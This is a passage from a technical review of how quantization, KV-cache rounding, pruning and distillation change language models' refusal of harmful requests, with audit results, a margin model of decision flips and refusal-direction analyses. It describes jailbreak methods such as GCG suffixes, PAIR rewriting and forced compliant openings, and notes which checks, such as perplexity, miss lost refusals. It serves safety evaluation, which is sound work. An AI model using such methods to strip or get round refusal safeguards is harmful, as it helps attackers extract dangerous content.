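The keyword search uses about 15 patterns and misses contractions such as "I can't", so a build that only rewords its refusals appears to comply. Under the judge's scoring, the AWQ and GPTQ builds still show large drops, but the drops in all three GGUF builds shrink to less than 10 points. The other two of the ten builds, AWQ and GPTQ versions of Mistral 7B, show keyword drops of 16 and 12 points. These drops are weak evidence because the keyword search already misses most of that model's refusals.

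The keyword and judge results also disagree for models other than Mistral. In Banterhearts' *Technical Report 142 v3* (2026), they differ by more than 20 points in 23 of the 51 combinations. The sample size is also a limitation. Banterhearts calculates that the test could reliably detect only changes of about 18 points or more, and five of the ten drops are smaller than that.

Kadadekar also had a second judge, Claude Sonnet 4, relabel 11,470 replies. It agreed with the first judge on 90% of them, and all ten builds kept their classifications. Those unchanged classifications are hard to reconcile with the small judge-measured drops in the table, unless the classification still depended on the keyword counts.

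### Whether the originals were a fair baseline

A paired comparison should change only the weights, but Kadadekar also changed the software. The baselines and GGUF files ran in Ollama, a program built on llama.cpp, while the AWQ and GPTQ builds ran in the Transformers library. Banterhearts reports that both groups received the same prompt templates. For the two 7B models, the baseline was already quantized to 8 bits.

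It also matters whether each baseline was a safety-trained chat model that received prompts in its own chat format, the markers and layout it saw in training. Without that format, a chat model may continue a harmful request as ordinary text instead of refusing it. Three of the six sources were clearly chat models, since Kadadekar's 2026 model cards for the Mistral build and both Qwen builds name a chat-trained Instruct version as the source.

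Phi-2, which has one of the largest drops, is a base model that Microsoft released without training on human feedback, although Banterhearts lists it as having had such training. Its prompt template is a plain "Instruct" line followed by an "Output" line. A base model may still decline some requests because its training text contained refusals. If quantization reduces those refusals, the result doesn't tell us much about models trained to refuse. The size of the drop is also uncertain, because the Banterhearts model card gives the GPTQ build a raw refusal rate of 1% but a judged rate of 32% on AdvBench, the set of plainly harmful requests.

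The two biggest drops are in Llama 3.2 1B. The baseline was evidently a chat model, since the judge labeled all its responses as refusals. But Kadadekar's paper doesn't specify the exact checkpoint or chat format, or whether they were the same for the baseline and the AWQ and GPTQ builds.

Something besides rounding may have changed, because both builds scored much higher than the original on quality. BERTScore, which measures how close a reply is in meaning to a reference answer, rose by 8.3 points with AWQ and 8.5 with GPTQ, and a measure of word overlap rose by 26 and 27. Rounding rarely improves a model, and the two methods produce different rounding errors, so such similar gains suggest a shared cause, perhaps the software or the prompt format.

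Banterhearts offers two other explanations for the builds' higher quality scores. One is that the builds wrote long harmful answers where the original gave short refusals, but the quality prompts were ordinary tasks, not harmful requests. The other, in its *Technical Report 125 v3*, is that the gains are artifacts of degenerate, repetitive output. If so, the builds were not of good quality after all, and a check for repetition might have caught them.

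Running the unquantized Llama in Transformers with identical prompts would settle the question. In a much smaller test, the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model and its AWQ build ran in the same software, and the AWQ build complied with none of the 12 harmful prompts that the original refused. With so few prompts, the true compliance rate on such prompts could be as high as 24%, so the result doesn't rule out the 16-point drop in the main audit, as scored by the judge.

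The audit is weak evidence that AWQ and GPTQ themselves cause 60-point drops in refusal. Someone using one of these packages may not care whether the weights or the software caused the drop, since the package refuses less either way.

### Looking for warning signs

Kadadekar next tested whether three internal measurements could identify the dangerous builds among 17 versions of the six models. The measurements were how uncertain a model is about the first token of its reply, the refusal direction (a pattern of internal activity that distinguishes requests the model refuses from those it answers), and whether the model's confidence had drifted. None of them separated the dangerous builds from the others. The refusal direction was almost the same in every build as in its original, with a cosine similarity above 0.97, where 1 means identical.

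The fourth measurement was the rounding error in neurons that respond very differently to harmful and harmless prompts. Banterhearts' *Technical Report 146* found 1.39 times as much error in these neurons as in the rest, but they had more error in all eleven AWQ and GPTQ builds, so the measurement can't distinguish the dangerous ones. The report also found that models with a weaker refusal direction, such as the two Llamas, were more likely to produce dangerous builds. Phi-2 is an exception, with the strongest direction of the four models listed and one of the largest drops.

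The wording of refusals was more informative. A chat model tends to open its refusals in the same few ways. In builds that refused less, the usual opening became rarer and the refusals longer. Kadadekar's Refusal Template Stability Index (RTSI) combines four features: the share of refusals with the most common opening, the share with a unique opening, the variety of openings, and the average length of a refusal. It takes the size of each feature's change from the original, rescales it to between 0 and 1 across the whole dataset, and adds up the results:

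RTSI = *w*<sub>1</sub>*φ*<sub>1</sub> + *w*<sub>2</sub>*φ*<sub>2</sub> + *w*<sub>3</sub>*φ*<sub>3</sub> + *w*<sub>4</sub>*φ*<sub>4</sub>

Each *φ* is the rescaled change in one feature, and its weight *w* is larger if that feature correlated more strongly with lost refusals. A score below 0.10 counts as low risk, and a score of 0.40 or more counts as high risk. The GPTQ build of Llama 3.2 1B scored 0.43. The share of its refusals that began with the most common opening fell by 34 points, and its average refusal grew by 68 tokens.

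The screen flagged all ten dangerous builds for direct safety testing and rated 23 of the 45 non-baseline combinations low risk. Kadadekar got the same result after refitting the screen's weights with each combination left out in turn, but had already chosen the features and cutoffs using the full set. Kadadekar therefore advises recalibrating the score before using it elsewhere.

RTSI may not save much work, either, because a tester has to collect refusals from both versions to compute it and could count them at the same time. There is also some circularity, because the index measures changes in wording and the keyword counts are sensitive to those same changes. A build that refuses just as often but in different words could get a high RTSI and a low measured refusal rate.

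### 4-bit builds that refuse as much or more

Prasad and Pal (2026), in *The Joint Effect of Quantization and Sampling Temperature on LLM Safety Alignment*, reach a much more reassuring conclusion. They tested nine chat models from six families at three precisions (16-bit, 8-bit GPTQ and 4-bit AWQ). They also varied the sampling temperature, which controls the randomness of each token choice, from 0 to 1. Six models jointly judged about 322,000 replies from 161 configurations.

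In seven of the nine models, the success rate of attacks stayed the same or fell at 4 bits. The clear exception was SmolLM3-3B, which had the weakest safety before quantization and whose attack success rate rose from 18.5% to 36.0%. A weak starting point can't fully explain large drops in refusal, since Llama 3.2 1B refused almost everything in Kadadekar's audit before quantization. Prasad and Pal used GPTQ for all their 8-bit builds and AWQ for all their 4-bit builds, so they can't separate the effect of precision from that of the quantization method.

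Higher temperature made individual decisions much less stable. At a temperature of 1, the share of unstable decisions reached 53% in vulnerable models, even where the average attack success rate changed little. Quantization and temperature together generally did no more damage than the two separately. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) reports a similar pattern without quantization. The flip rate for Llama 3.1 8B rose from 5.1% to 23.6% as temperature increased from 0 to 1. Auditors who sample one reply per prompt at high temperature can easily mistake this instability for an effect of compression.

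Kaya avoids most of this randomness by always choosing the most likely token, and uses an 8-bit build to measure churn, which is how much labels change for no important reason. In three models of 3 to 4 billion parameters, churn was 3% to 10%, but the rate of harmful compliance shifted by at most 1.2 percentage points. A few changed replies are therefore not evidence that a build has become less safe.

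Kaya tested three models and found that 4-bit quantization shifted two of them in opposite directions. The original Llama 3.2 3B complied with 45.0% of 400 jailbreak prompts, and its 4-bit build complied with 34.8%. The 4-bit build also refused more harmless requests written in the style of a jailbreak, so it had become more cautious overall. Qwen2.5 3B showed no significant shift on the same jailbreaks. But when Kaya supplied the first eight tokens of a compliant answer to a plainly harmful request, the 4-bit Qwen2.5 build went on to produce harmful content in 24.2% of cases, compared with 18.0% for the original. When measured with human labels, the increase was 19 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 6 to 33. Qwen3 4B didn't shift significantly in either test.

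Kaya also describes an audit by Kharinaev and colleagues (2025), who tested 66 quantized variants using a judge they checked against human labels. They found that no quantization method was consistently the safest.

### Rounding the attention state

KV-cache quantization can weaken refusal even though it doesn't change the weights. Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou (2026) tested this in *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* on eleven chat models, from 3.8 to 72 billion parameters, with 1,894 prompts from five benchmarks. Their main measure is the share of the original model's refusals that become compliance under quantization. It doesn't subtract changes from compliance to refusal, so random changes in responses can raise it even without a net shift. With simple 8-bit rounding, however, it was only 0.2% for Qwen2.5 7B, so random changes added little there.

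At 4 bits, Mistral 7B lost 15.2% of its refusals on AdvBench, but its perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, rose only 3%. An operator monitoring perplexity would barely have noticed a change. Conversely, at 3 bits, Llama 3.1 lost only 1.7% of its refusals, although its perplexity rose to 31, a sign of serious damage.

The precision at which refusal collapses varies widely between models. Qwen2.5 7B was already failing at 6 bits and lost 90% of its refusals at 4. Gemma 2 9B lost under 1% at 3 bits and 92% at 2. Refusal also collapsed in the much larger Qwen2.5 72B, which lost 98% at 2 bits. Some of these collapses probably involve gibberish more than useful help for an attacker. At 6 bits, Qwen2.5 7B's perplexity was about 1,800 times its normal level, and a judge that can only choose between refusal and compliance may label nonsense as compliance.

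At 2 bits, the models also became worse at distinguishing safe requests from unsafe ones. Yi 1.5 9B's refusal rate on safe prompts rose from 2% to 85%, yet it complied with 55% of the unsafe prompts it had previously refused.

Xu and colleagues also tested vLLM, software that companies use to serve models, with two 8-bit floating-point formats for the cache. Qwen2.5 7B lost 30.3% of its refusals with one and 7.1% with the other. The worse format uses more of its eight bits to cover a wide range of values, which leaves fewer for precision. So storing the cache in 8 bits doesn't guarantee that refusals will survive.

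### Sources of disagreement

Audits conflict partly because they use different prompts. Belkhiter, Zizzo and Maffeis (2024), in *HarmLevelBench*, put 56 harmful questions to Vicuna 13B. Human labelers found that the original model answered 34% of the plain questions and its AWQ-quantized version answered 45%, a difference of six questions. But GCG, an attack that appends a string of characters tuned to make the model comply, succeeded less often on the quantized version (66% of questions) than on the original (93%).

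GCG succeeded even less often, on 43% of questions, when Belkhiter and colleagues reused strings they had tuned on the original model. A string tuned to one set of weights tends to lose its effect when the weights change, so an audit that reuses old attack strings will make a build look safer than it is against an attacker who tunes new strings on that build.

The scoring method can also reverse a result. PAIR, another attack in the same study, has a second language model keep rewriting the request until the target complies. It worked less often on the AWQ build than on the original when scored by human labels (86% against 95%), but more often when scored by keyword matching (98% against 93%).

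Two builds made with the same method and number of bits can also behave very differently. The model card *Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct-c1sim* compares 4-bit GPTQ builds of Llama 3.1 8B made with and without a setting that controls the order in which the software rounds the weights. The build made without it refused nothing and solved 1% of a set of mathematics problems, while the build made with it refused 91% of the time and solved 81%. An ordinary accuracy test would have caught the failure, but auditors who included the faulty build might have blamed GPTQ in general.

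Refusal rates can differ more between models than between precisions of the same model. *The Effect of Quantization on Clinical Benchmarks* (2026) measured refusal of harmful medical requests in five models. At 16 bits, their refusal rates ranged from 10% to 75%, a wider gap than quantization caused in any of them. The largest relative drop it highlights at 4 bits was 28%, in Meditron 7B, whose refusal rate fell from 10.2% to 7.3%. Reporting only the relative change would make the effect of quantization look large in a model that rarely refused even at 16 bits.

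Most audits use only English prompts, which may understate the problem. A comparison of English, Korean and Arabic found that quantization damaged safety more outside English. A plausible reason is that models get less safety training in other languages and so refuse less firmly in them. The comparison also found that dynamic quantization, which sets the rounding range while the model runs, was more stable than static quantization, which fixes the range in advance.

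### What recurs and what does not

Ordinary 8-bit builds usually refuse about as often as their originals. The main exception is the floating-point caches in vLLM. The largest judge-measured change among Kadadekar's 8-bit GGUF files was 2.6 points, close to Kaya's result. *Stochastic Monkeys at Play* (2024), which attacked models with random edits to prompts, likewise found that 8-bit quantization of weights and activations maintained safety, while 4-bit weights tended to reduce it.

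The risk of reduced refusal is higher at 2 or 3 bits, especially in small models. Park and colleagues (2026) tested GGUF builds by writing the start of a compliant answer into the model's turn in the chat format. According to Kaya's summary of their results, failures at 2 bits were concentrated in the smallest models. Low precision doesn't always reduce refusal, though. In Kadadekar's audit, the judge counted more refusals from phi-2 at 2 bits (79%) than at 16 bits (70%), although Banterhearts suspects that some of these refusals were garbled text.

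In every format, a model's general quality is a poor predictor of whether it refuses. For each of the 36 pairs of quality and safety measures in Kadadekar's audit, the correlation was positive in some models and negative in others. Very poor quality is still a good reason to reject a build.

Quantizing to 4 bits does not shift refusal in a consistent direction, even within one model. Kadadekar's AWQ build of Llama 3.2 3B refused 23 points less often than its baseline. Kaya's default 4-bit build of the same model complied with jailbreaks 10 points less often, and Kaya's Q4_K_M file showed no shift. The two audits used different prompts and software, but Kaya's two builds came from the same original and were tested on the same prompts. Kaya attributes the shift in the default build to its particular pattern of rounding error, which cannot be determined from the format's name or the number of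 bits.

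## How rounding error changes refusal

Quantization changes nearly all of a model's weights but leaves most of its decisions to refuse or comply unchanged. The decisions that change tend to be those where the original model only slightly favored one response. This suggests that rounding adds a small random error to every decision and overturns those that were nearly tied. This explanation predicts fairly well which decisions are at risk, but it doesn't account for why one quantized model refuses less than its original and another refuses more.

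### The margin model

The margin, *m*, is how strongly a model favors its chosen response over the alternative before compression. For a refusal, a tester could take the log-probability that the reply opens by refusing, minus the log-probability that it opens by helping. Suppose quantization adds an error to this margin, and the error follows a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation *s*. The decision flips when the error is negative and larger than the margin, so

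P(flip) = Φ(-*m*/*s*),

where Φ(*x*) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below *x*. A decision with a margin of three times *s* flips about 0.1% of the time. The probability is 2% when the margin is twice *s*, 16% when the two are equal, and 31% when the margin is half of *s*.

Random flips can leave the overall rate of harmful compliance unchanged. Suppose a model refuses 500 of 1,000 harmful requests and complies with the other 500. In each group, 100 decisions have a margin of half of *s*, and the rest have margins too large to flip. About 31 refusals switch to compliance and about 31 compliant responses switch to refusal, so harmful compliance stays at 50% while churn is 6.2%.

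The flips cancel only if the model narrowly refuses as many requests as it narrowly complies with. If it refuses 900 harmful requests, 200 of them narrowly, and complies with 100, 50 of them narrowly, about 62 refusals become compliance and about 15 cases of compliance become refusals. Harmful compliance rises from 10% to almost 15%. Random error that favors neither response can therefore make a model that refuses nearly everything refuse less often.

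The error may also favor one side. In the first example, suppose rounding also moves every margin toward compliance by half of *s*. Then 50 of the 100 narrow refusals flip, but only 16 of the 100 narrow cases of compliance do. Harmful compliance rises by 3.4 percentage points, but churn, at 6.6%, is almost unchanged. Churn alone therefore can't show whether the error is random or consistently favors one side.

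Xu and colleagues apply the formula to refusal when the attention state is quantized. They argue that if a model's refusals all have narrow margins, the refusals fail together once the error is as large as those margins. This would help explain why Gemma 2 9B lost under 1% of its refusals at 3 bits but 92% at 2 bits. However, Φ(-*m*/*s*) never exceeds 50%, so random error alone can't produce a 92% loss. The rounding must also have pushed the model toward compliance, or damaged its replies so badly that the judge mislabeled them.

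### Tests on reward models

The most thorough test of the formula uses reward models, which score replies so that developers can train a chat model or pick the best of several answers. Shewale, Kumar and Yadav (2026), in *The Vulnerability Window*, quantized eight of them to 4 bits. Each decision is a comparison of two replies' scores, and the margin is the difference between them. This makes both *m* and *s* easy to measure, since *s* is the standard deviation of the changes in the margins.

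Across 30 combinations of model and quantization method, 89% to 100% of flips occurred in decisions with a margin below 2*s*. The formula overestimated the number of flips in all 30, usually by 20% to 45%. For the smallest model in NF4, a common 4-bit format, it predicted that 11.8% of decisions would flip, but only 7.5% did.

In one model, flips in opposite directions almost completely cancelled out. Its accuracy on 2,985 pairs of replies went from 88.41% to 88.38%, even though 119 of its decisions changed, 60 from right to wrong and 59 from wrong to right.

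Larger models had fewer close decisions. The share with a margin below 2*s* fell from 25% in a 0.6-billion-parameter model to 7% in an 8-billion-parameter model from the same family. If refusal behaves the same way, rounding error is most likely to change refusals in the small models that run on phones and laptops.

The formula did worse on chat models that judge by naming the better of two replies. It underestimated the flips in two of six settings. With one method, it predicted that 23.6% of Qwen2.5 3B's decisions would flip, but 37.6% did, including many with margins of three to five times *s*. This matters for refusal because a chat model also refuses by generating text, not by computing a score.

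Even where the formula mispredicted the number of flips, the margin was still a good predictor of which decisions would flip. On the main benchmark, when a flipped decision was paired at random with an unflipped one, the flipped decision had the smaller margin 93% of the time. However, Shewale and colleagues predicted the overall flip rate more accurately by measuring it on 200 problems, with an average error of 1.0 points compared with 2.4 for the formula.

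The formula also doesn't predict which way a choice will flip. In another test, the reward models had to pick a correct solution from among persuasive wrong ones. NF4 made one family of models easier to fool, with 73 flips to a wrong solution and 35 to the correct one. In a second family, 13 flips were to a wrong solution and 41 to the correct one.

### Shrinking margins

Wu, Dhiman and Koshiyama (2026) propose that quantization weakens decisions systematically, based on sixteen language models. Khan and Tiwari (2026), in *Sirius-Tiamat*, give their rule as

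*m*′ ≈ *c* × *m* + *b*,

where *m*′ is the margin after quantization and *c* is usually below one. Wu and colleagues found that a line fitted in this way predicts how many decisions flip.

Shrinkage makes a decision easier for other error to flip, but it can't flip the decision alone, because a positive margin multiplied by a positive number stays positive. If quantization shrinks a margin of twice *s* by a fifth, the chance of a flip rises from 2.3% to 5.5%.

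*HiFA4* (2026), a paper on running a model's attention computation in 4 bits, offers some support. Direct 4-bit rounding noticeably narrowed the gap between the model's top two options, even on questions the model still answered correctly, so an accuracy test would not have detected the change.

Khan and Tiwari found a different pattern in Laya, a 421-million-parameter model that chooses among named options. They rounded its weights to between 8 and 3 bits and fitted the same line. The slope *c* stayed between 0.95 and 1.01, so at each bit width, margins fell by roughly the same amount regardless of their size. This drop grew from 0.02 at 8 bits to 1.23 at 3 bits, and the margins became much noisier. Because they always measured the margin of the option that the original model had chosen, the drop weakens every decision and doesn't favor any particular answer.

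In *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, Felicio (2026) examined how 802 compressed or deliberately perturbed copies of 19 models choose each next token. Where the top two tokens were nearly tied, compression reduced the margin between them in about half of cases (a median of 50.4%) and increased it in the rest, so it did not weaken close decisions overall. For the same overall change in a model's predictions, compression moved margins about as much as random noise in the weights did.

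These results may be compatible. Proportional shrinkage has little effect on small margins. With *c* = 0.9, a margin of 5 loses 0.5, but a margin of 0.5 loses only 0.05, which is easy to miss among larger random changes. Felicio examines token choices in general text, where there is no reason for errors to favor one kind of token. But refusal is a single behavior that recurs across many prompts, so the same error could push many decisions in the same direction.

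Some evidence suggests that real rounding error affects refusal more than random noise does. Kaya, Razan and Shivam (2026) compared the two using the margins of a reply's first token. The weakest refusals failed first, as the margin model predicts, but real 4-bit rounding error flipped more decisions than the noise model predicted.

### An 8-bit comparison and two 4-bit shifts

Kaya's November 2026 study tests whether rounding pushes refusal in one direction. It compares 4-bit builds of Qwen2.5 3B, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen3 4B with 8-bit baselines of the same models.

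Most replies from the 8-bit builds differed from the original models' replies, even though the models' predictions hardly changed. When the tester had started the reply, 8% of Qwen2.5's 8-bit replies matched the original model's token for token, as did 35% of Llama's and 7% of Qwen3's. These differences account for the 3% to 10% churn at 8 bits, which produced almost no net shift in harmful compliance.

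Running the original Qwen2.5 and Llama again reproduced all 100 test replies exactly, so the software wasn't responsible. *The Noise Floor of a Quantization Comparison* (2026), however, reports that in a different setup, restarting the vLLM serving software alone could change 20 decisions in one model and 22 in another. Kaya attributes the changed labels to near-ties early in the reply. When two tokens are almost equally likely, a tiny change can switch which one the model outputs, and the rest of the reply follows from that token.

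At 4 bits, churn roughly doubled to 18.0%, 18.5% and 8.0%. Llama's flips canceled exactly, with 52 prompts changing in each direction, but the flips in two other comparisons did not.

The first was Llama's drop in compliance with jailbreaks, from 45.0% to 34.8%, when the model was free to begin its own reply. The 4-bit build stopped complying on 54 prompts and started complying on 13. Kaya had noticed the drop on a separate set of 200 prompts and predicted its direction before running the 400 new ones. Retesting was useful because Qwen3's 10-point rise on the first set shrank to 3.8 points on the new prompts and was no longer significant after correction for multiple tests.

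The 4-bit Llama also refused harmless requests written like jailbreaks more often (15.2%, up from 9.5%), but its refusal rate on ordinary safe requests did not rise.

The second was a rise in Qwen2.5's harmful content from 18.0% to 24.2% under a forced start, where the tester supplies the opening words of the reply. The 4-bit build produced harmful content on 68 prompts where the original hadn't, and the reverse happened on 33. The increase was larger with human labels, at 19 points, probably because most replies hit the length cap.

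Each model shifted in only one of the two settings. When Kaya started Llama's replies to the same jailbreak prompts with a generic compliant opening, the shift disappeared. This suggests that rounding had changed how Llama began its replies.

### Mirrored, shuffled and scaled errors

To test whether any disturbance of this size would have had the same effects, Kaya added artificial errors to the weights in copies of the original 16-bit models. In the earlier example of three weights, rounding changed them by -0.02, +0.03 and 0. The mirrored version reverses the signs, so the changes become +0.02, -0.03 and 0. The half-size and double-size versions halve and double each change, and the shuffled version assigns the same changes to different weights in the group. The Gaussian version replaces the changes with random values of the same overall size.

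The last two columns give the shift in compliance in percentage points, for Qwen2.5 under a forced start and for Llama on jailbreaks:

| Version | Changes to the example weights | Qwen2.5 3B | Llama 3.2 3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real 4-bit build | -0.02, +0.03, 0 | +6.2 | -10.3 |
| Mirrored | +0.02, -0.03, 0 | -3.0 | +3.7 |
| Half size | -0.01, +0.015, 0 | +2.7 | -5.8 |
| Double size | -0.04, +0.06, 0 | +10.7 | -17.8 |
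| Shuffled, three versions | for example +0.03, 0, -0.02 | +2.7, -1.8, +0.9 | -7.3, -1.0, -6.0 |
| Gaussian, three versions | random | +2.0, +1.1, -2.5 | +6.5, +0.3, +0.8 |

As a check, Kaya also added the real error to the original weights without using the 4-bit format. The shifts were +4.8 and -10.7, close to those of the real builds.

The mirrored version's errors are exactly as large as the real build's, but the estimated shifts have opposite signs, which suggests that the size of the error is not all that matters. The part of the shift that reverses with the error is [*f*(1) - *f*(-1)]/2, where *f*(1) is the shift from the real error and *f*(-1) is the shift from its mirror image. This part is +4.6 points for Qwen2.5 and -7.0 for Llama. The part that stays the same, [*f*(1) + *f*(-1)]/2, is +1.6 for Qwen2.5 and -3.3 for Llama. Up to a third of Llama's shift might come from a general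 tendency to become more cautious when something disturbs its weights.

Scaling up the real rounding error shifted refusal further in the same direction, almost linearly from the error's mirror image to double its size. The six random versions shifted refusal by an average of +0.4 points for Qwen2.5 and -1.1 for Llama, and the real builds differed clearly from both averages.

The evidence is less clear for Llama. Its three shuffled versions average -4.8 points, nearly half the real shift, while its Gaussian versions average +2.5. Some of the effect may therefore depend on the set of error values in each group and not on which weight gets which value, but three versions of each kind are too few to tell. In both models, the mirrored results differ clearly from the real builds but are not statistically significant on their own.

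The random versions also help explain how the margin model can be right about individual decisions and still miss a shift. In its simplest form, the model gives each prompt an independent error, so errors in opposite directions tend to cancel. But a build has one fixed set of rounding errors that affects every prompt, and any part of the effect that is common to many prompts doesn't cancel within that build. One Gaussian version made Llama 6.5 points more compliant, and one shuffled version made it 7.3 points less compliant. Such effects average out over many builds, but they remain for a user who has only one build.

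### Size of the damage and direction of the shift

General measures of damage did not predict these shifts. Llama's 4-bit build had the largest shift on jailbreaks but the smallest rise in perplexity, about 4% on the original model's harmless replies, compared with about 15% for both Qwen models. With half the real rounding error, Llama's perplexity rose by only about 0.5%, but its compliance with jailbreaks had already fallen by 5.8 points, a change that a perplexity check would probably have missed.

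Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Aligned but Fragile*, found a similar mismatch in a larger model, Llama 3 8B. Quantizing its weights to 4 bits raised perplexity from 8.3 to 9.0 and harmful compliance from 10.7% to 21.0%. Adding mild random noise to the weights instead raised perplexity more, to 10.4, but harmful compliance only to 14.7%. They didn't match the size of the noise to the rounding error, so this is weaker evidence than the results from the mirrored and shuffled versions.

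Other quantization methods gave different shifts in the same models. AWQ reproduced Qwen2.5's shift (+4.8 points) but not Llama's (+1.0, which could be chance). GPTQ reproduced about half of Llama's shift (-5.2 points). Q4_K_M produced no significant shift in either model, though it changed 15.8% and 11.5% of the labels.

Similarity between rounding errors doesn't explain this pattern well. GPTQ's errors had a cosine similarity of about 0.3 with the default build's, which fits its partial effect on Llama. But MXFP4, another 4-bit format, made Llama 16 points less compliant even though its errors were almost unrelated to the default's, with a similarity of 0.07.

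By contrast, different quantization methods tend to produce large errors on the same texts. *Why Do Some Inputs Break Low-Bit LLM Quantization?* (Chang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared 50 pairs of 3- and 4-bit methods on models with 7 to 70 billion parameters and found an average correlation of 0.82 between the two methods' errors. Testing one quantized build might therefore help find the prompts whose responses are most likely to change in another, though it would not show which way they will change.

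### Limits of three small models

Refusal shifted in two of the three models, which shows that ordinary 4-bit quantization can move it in either direction. These results don't establish how often this happens, how large the typical shift is, or which builds are at risk. Kaya chose Llama and Qwen2.5 for the main experiment because they had shifted, so the experiment helps explain those two cases but can't be used to estimate how common such shifts are.

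The three models come from two companies and have 3 to 4 billion parameters. Larger models may have fewer close decisions, as Shewale and colleagues' larger reward models did, but no one has repeated the mirrored-error test on a large chat model. The results also don't cover models that reason before answering, or the compression that companies use on their own servers. Kaya's main tests used one reply per prompt, always took the most likely token, and stopped at 128 tokens.

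The measurements are also limited because only the forced-start comparisons have human labels, and Kaya assigned all of them. The evidence for Llama's drop on jailbreaks comes from two automated judges, but both found a drop, one of 10.3 points and the other of 7.2.

### The refusal direction

A natural place to look for the cause is the refusal direction. Researchers find it by averaging a model's activity at one layer and token position over many harmful requests, and subtracting the average over harmless ones:

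*r* = *μ*<sub>harmful</sub> - *μ*<sub>harmless</sub>.

They repeat this at every layer and several token positions, then keep the direction that best controls refusal. Removing it should make the model comply with harmful requests, and adding it should make the model refuse harmless ones.

Chhabra and Khalili (2025) ran these tests on compressed versions of Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B in *Towards Understanding and Improving Refusal in Compressed Models via Mechanistic Interpretability*. A single direction still controlled refusal in every version. In the 8-bit and AWQ builds, it came from the same layer and token position as in the original model. Kaya cites their finding that the directions in these builds were almost identical to the original, with a cosine similarity above 0.99. In four of the five pruned models, the best direction came from a different layer or position.

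Chhabra and Khalili link changes in a model's refusal direction to a loss of safety, since attacks generally succeeded more often on the pruned models. But their table of attack results covers only compressed models whose refusal direction had changed. Without results for models whose direction stayed the same, it can't show that the change caused the loss. The audit *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* also found builds that refused far less than their originals even though their refusal direction was almost the same.

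Rounding error can move a model's activity on a given prompt along the refusal direction without changing the direction itself. Kaya measured this shift just before the model began to generate. In Qwen2.5, the 4-bit build's activity moved 0.80 units away from refusal, and the mirrored version's moved 0.13 units toward it. Half the error moved the activity 0.36 units away from refusal, and double the error moved it 2.16 units away. These shifts match the changes in behavior.

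In other builds, movement away from refusal did not match a rise in harmful compliance. A Gaussian version and the MXFP4 build moved almost as far, by 0.66 and 0.61 units, but their harmful compliance did not rise significantly. Across fifteen builds of Qwen2.5, the correlation between movement and compliance was -0.44, which could be due to chance. The default 4-bit build moved even further, by 1.42 units, when it was free to begin its own reply, but its behavior did not change in that setting.

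Llama's results were also mixed. Its 4-bit build moved slightly toward refusal, as its lower compliance would suggest, and the correlation across fourteen builds was -0.54, just statistically significant. But the version with double the error, which had the largest drop in compliance, moved away from refusal. So far, measuring the refusal direction can't replace counting refusals.

### Where refusal arises in the network

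Refusal depends on many weights, and a change in one place can offset a change in another. Zong, Mohanty and Krishnamachari (2026), in *Localizing Safety Alignment*, looked for the most important weights by copying weights from a safety-trained model into a matching model without that training. They tested two pairs of models, using prompts that the safety-trained model refused and the other answered.

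Each layer of these models has an attention part, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward part, which processes each token's information separately. In the first pair, copying only the feed-forward weights produced 19, 17 and 27 refusals on three sets of 30 harmful prompts, while copying only the attention weights produced 5, 2 and 10. The second pair showed the same pattern. Copying the feed-forward weights could also transfer over-refusal. In the first pair, it led the model to refuse 11 of 30 harmless prompts, while copying the attention weights led it to refuse none.

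Zong and colleagues then copied the feed-forward weights in blocks of four layers, each time adding the block that increased refusal most. Layers 8 to 11 came first in all six searches. But the effects didn't add up, because in five of the searches, adding another block at some point reduced refusal. If that also holds for rounding errors, testing layers one at a time won't reliably predict the effect of quantizing them all.

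Xu and colleagues quantized the attention state of one layer at a time to 3 bits to find which layers are most fragile. In Qwen2.5 7B, quantizing the first layer alone eliminated 69% of refusals. In Gemma 2 9B, quantizing the most fragile layer eliminated only 5%. The damage was more spread out in Yi 1.5 9B, where 33 of the 48 layers each eliminated more than 10% of refusals when quantized.

They suggest refusal is fragile because it depends on a few directions that carry little of the model's total activity. They define a ratio, α, as the average energy per dimension in those directions divided by the average over all dimensions. If α is 0.01, the ratio of rounding noise to signal is a hundred times higher for refusal than for the model's activity as a whole. Perplexity reflects all of that activity, so it could stay almost unchanged while refusal failed. Values of α between 0.001 and 0.01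 would explain the gap they observed.

The weights that matter most for refusal are not necessarily the ones where rounding does the most harm. Liu and colleagues scored the layers of a safety-trained model with two standard pruning measures of importance and with a direct test of how much noise or quantization in each layer weakened safety. The pruning measures ranked the layers differently from the direct test. A developer who used the pruning scores to choose which layers to keep at high precision could therefore protect the wrong ones.

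## Pruned and distilled models compared with their sources

Pruned and distilled models, like quantized ones, can refuse about as often as their sources or far less often. The result depends on which weights pruning removes and what text the distilled model is trained on.

### How pruning software chooses weights

Pruning software scores each weight and removes the ones with the lowest scores. The simplest score is the weight's size. Wanda multiplies that size by the strength of the signals that reach the weight when the model processes sample text. SparseGPT also adjusts the remaining weights to compensate for the ones it removes.

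Suppose eight weights in a row are 0.9, -0.7, 0.05, 0.6, 0.02, 0.01, -0.03 and 0.8, and the software has to remove half of them by size. Unstructured pruning removes the four smallest. The 2:4 pattern requires two zeros among the first four weights and two among the last four, so the software has to remove 0.6 and keep -0.03. The 2:4 pattern therefore tends to do more damage, even though both methods remove half the weights.

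But the fixed pattern also makes pruning worthwhile by speeding up the model. When von Rad and colleagues pruned Llama 3.1 8B with Wanda, the unstructured version generated text only 2% faster than the original, while the 2:4 version was 72% faster. Neither version used less memory than the original.

### Safety, truthfulness and robustness

The same comparison scored compressed versions of two chat models on 30 reliability datasets. A score of 100 means a version did as well as its original. Truthfulness covers misinformation, hallucination and sycophancy, and robustness covers noisy or unfamiliar inputs.

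| Source and version | Safety | Truthfulness | Robustness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, Wanda, unstructured | 101 | 89 | 84 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Wanda, 2:4 | 96 | 56 | 73 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, SparseGPT, unstructured | 101 | 92 | 93 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, SparseGPT, 2:4 | 99 | 84 | 82 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, 4-bit AWQ | 98 | 91 | 99 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, 4-bit GPTQ | 84 | 93 | 97 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, distilled (Minitron-Depth) | 86 | 71 | 84 |
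| Llama 3.1 8B, distilled (Minitron-Width) | 84 | 54 | 79 |
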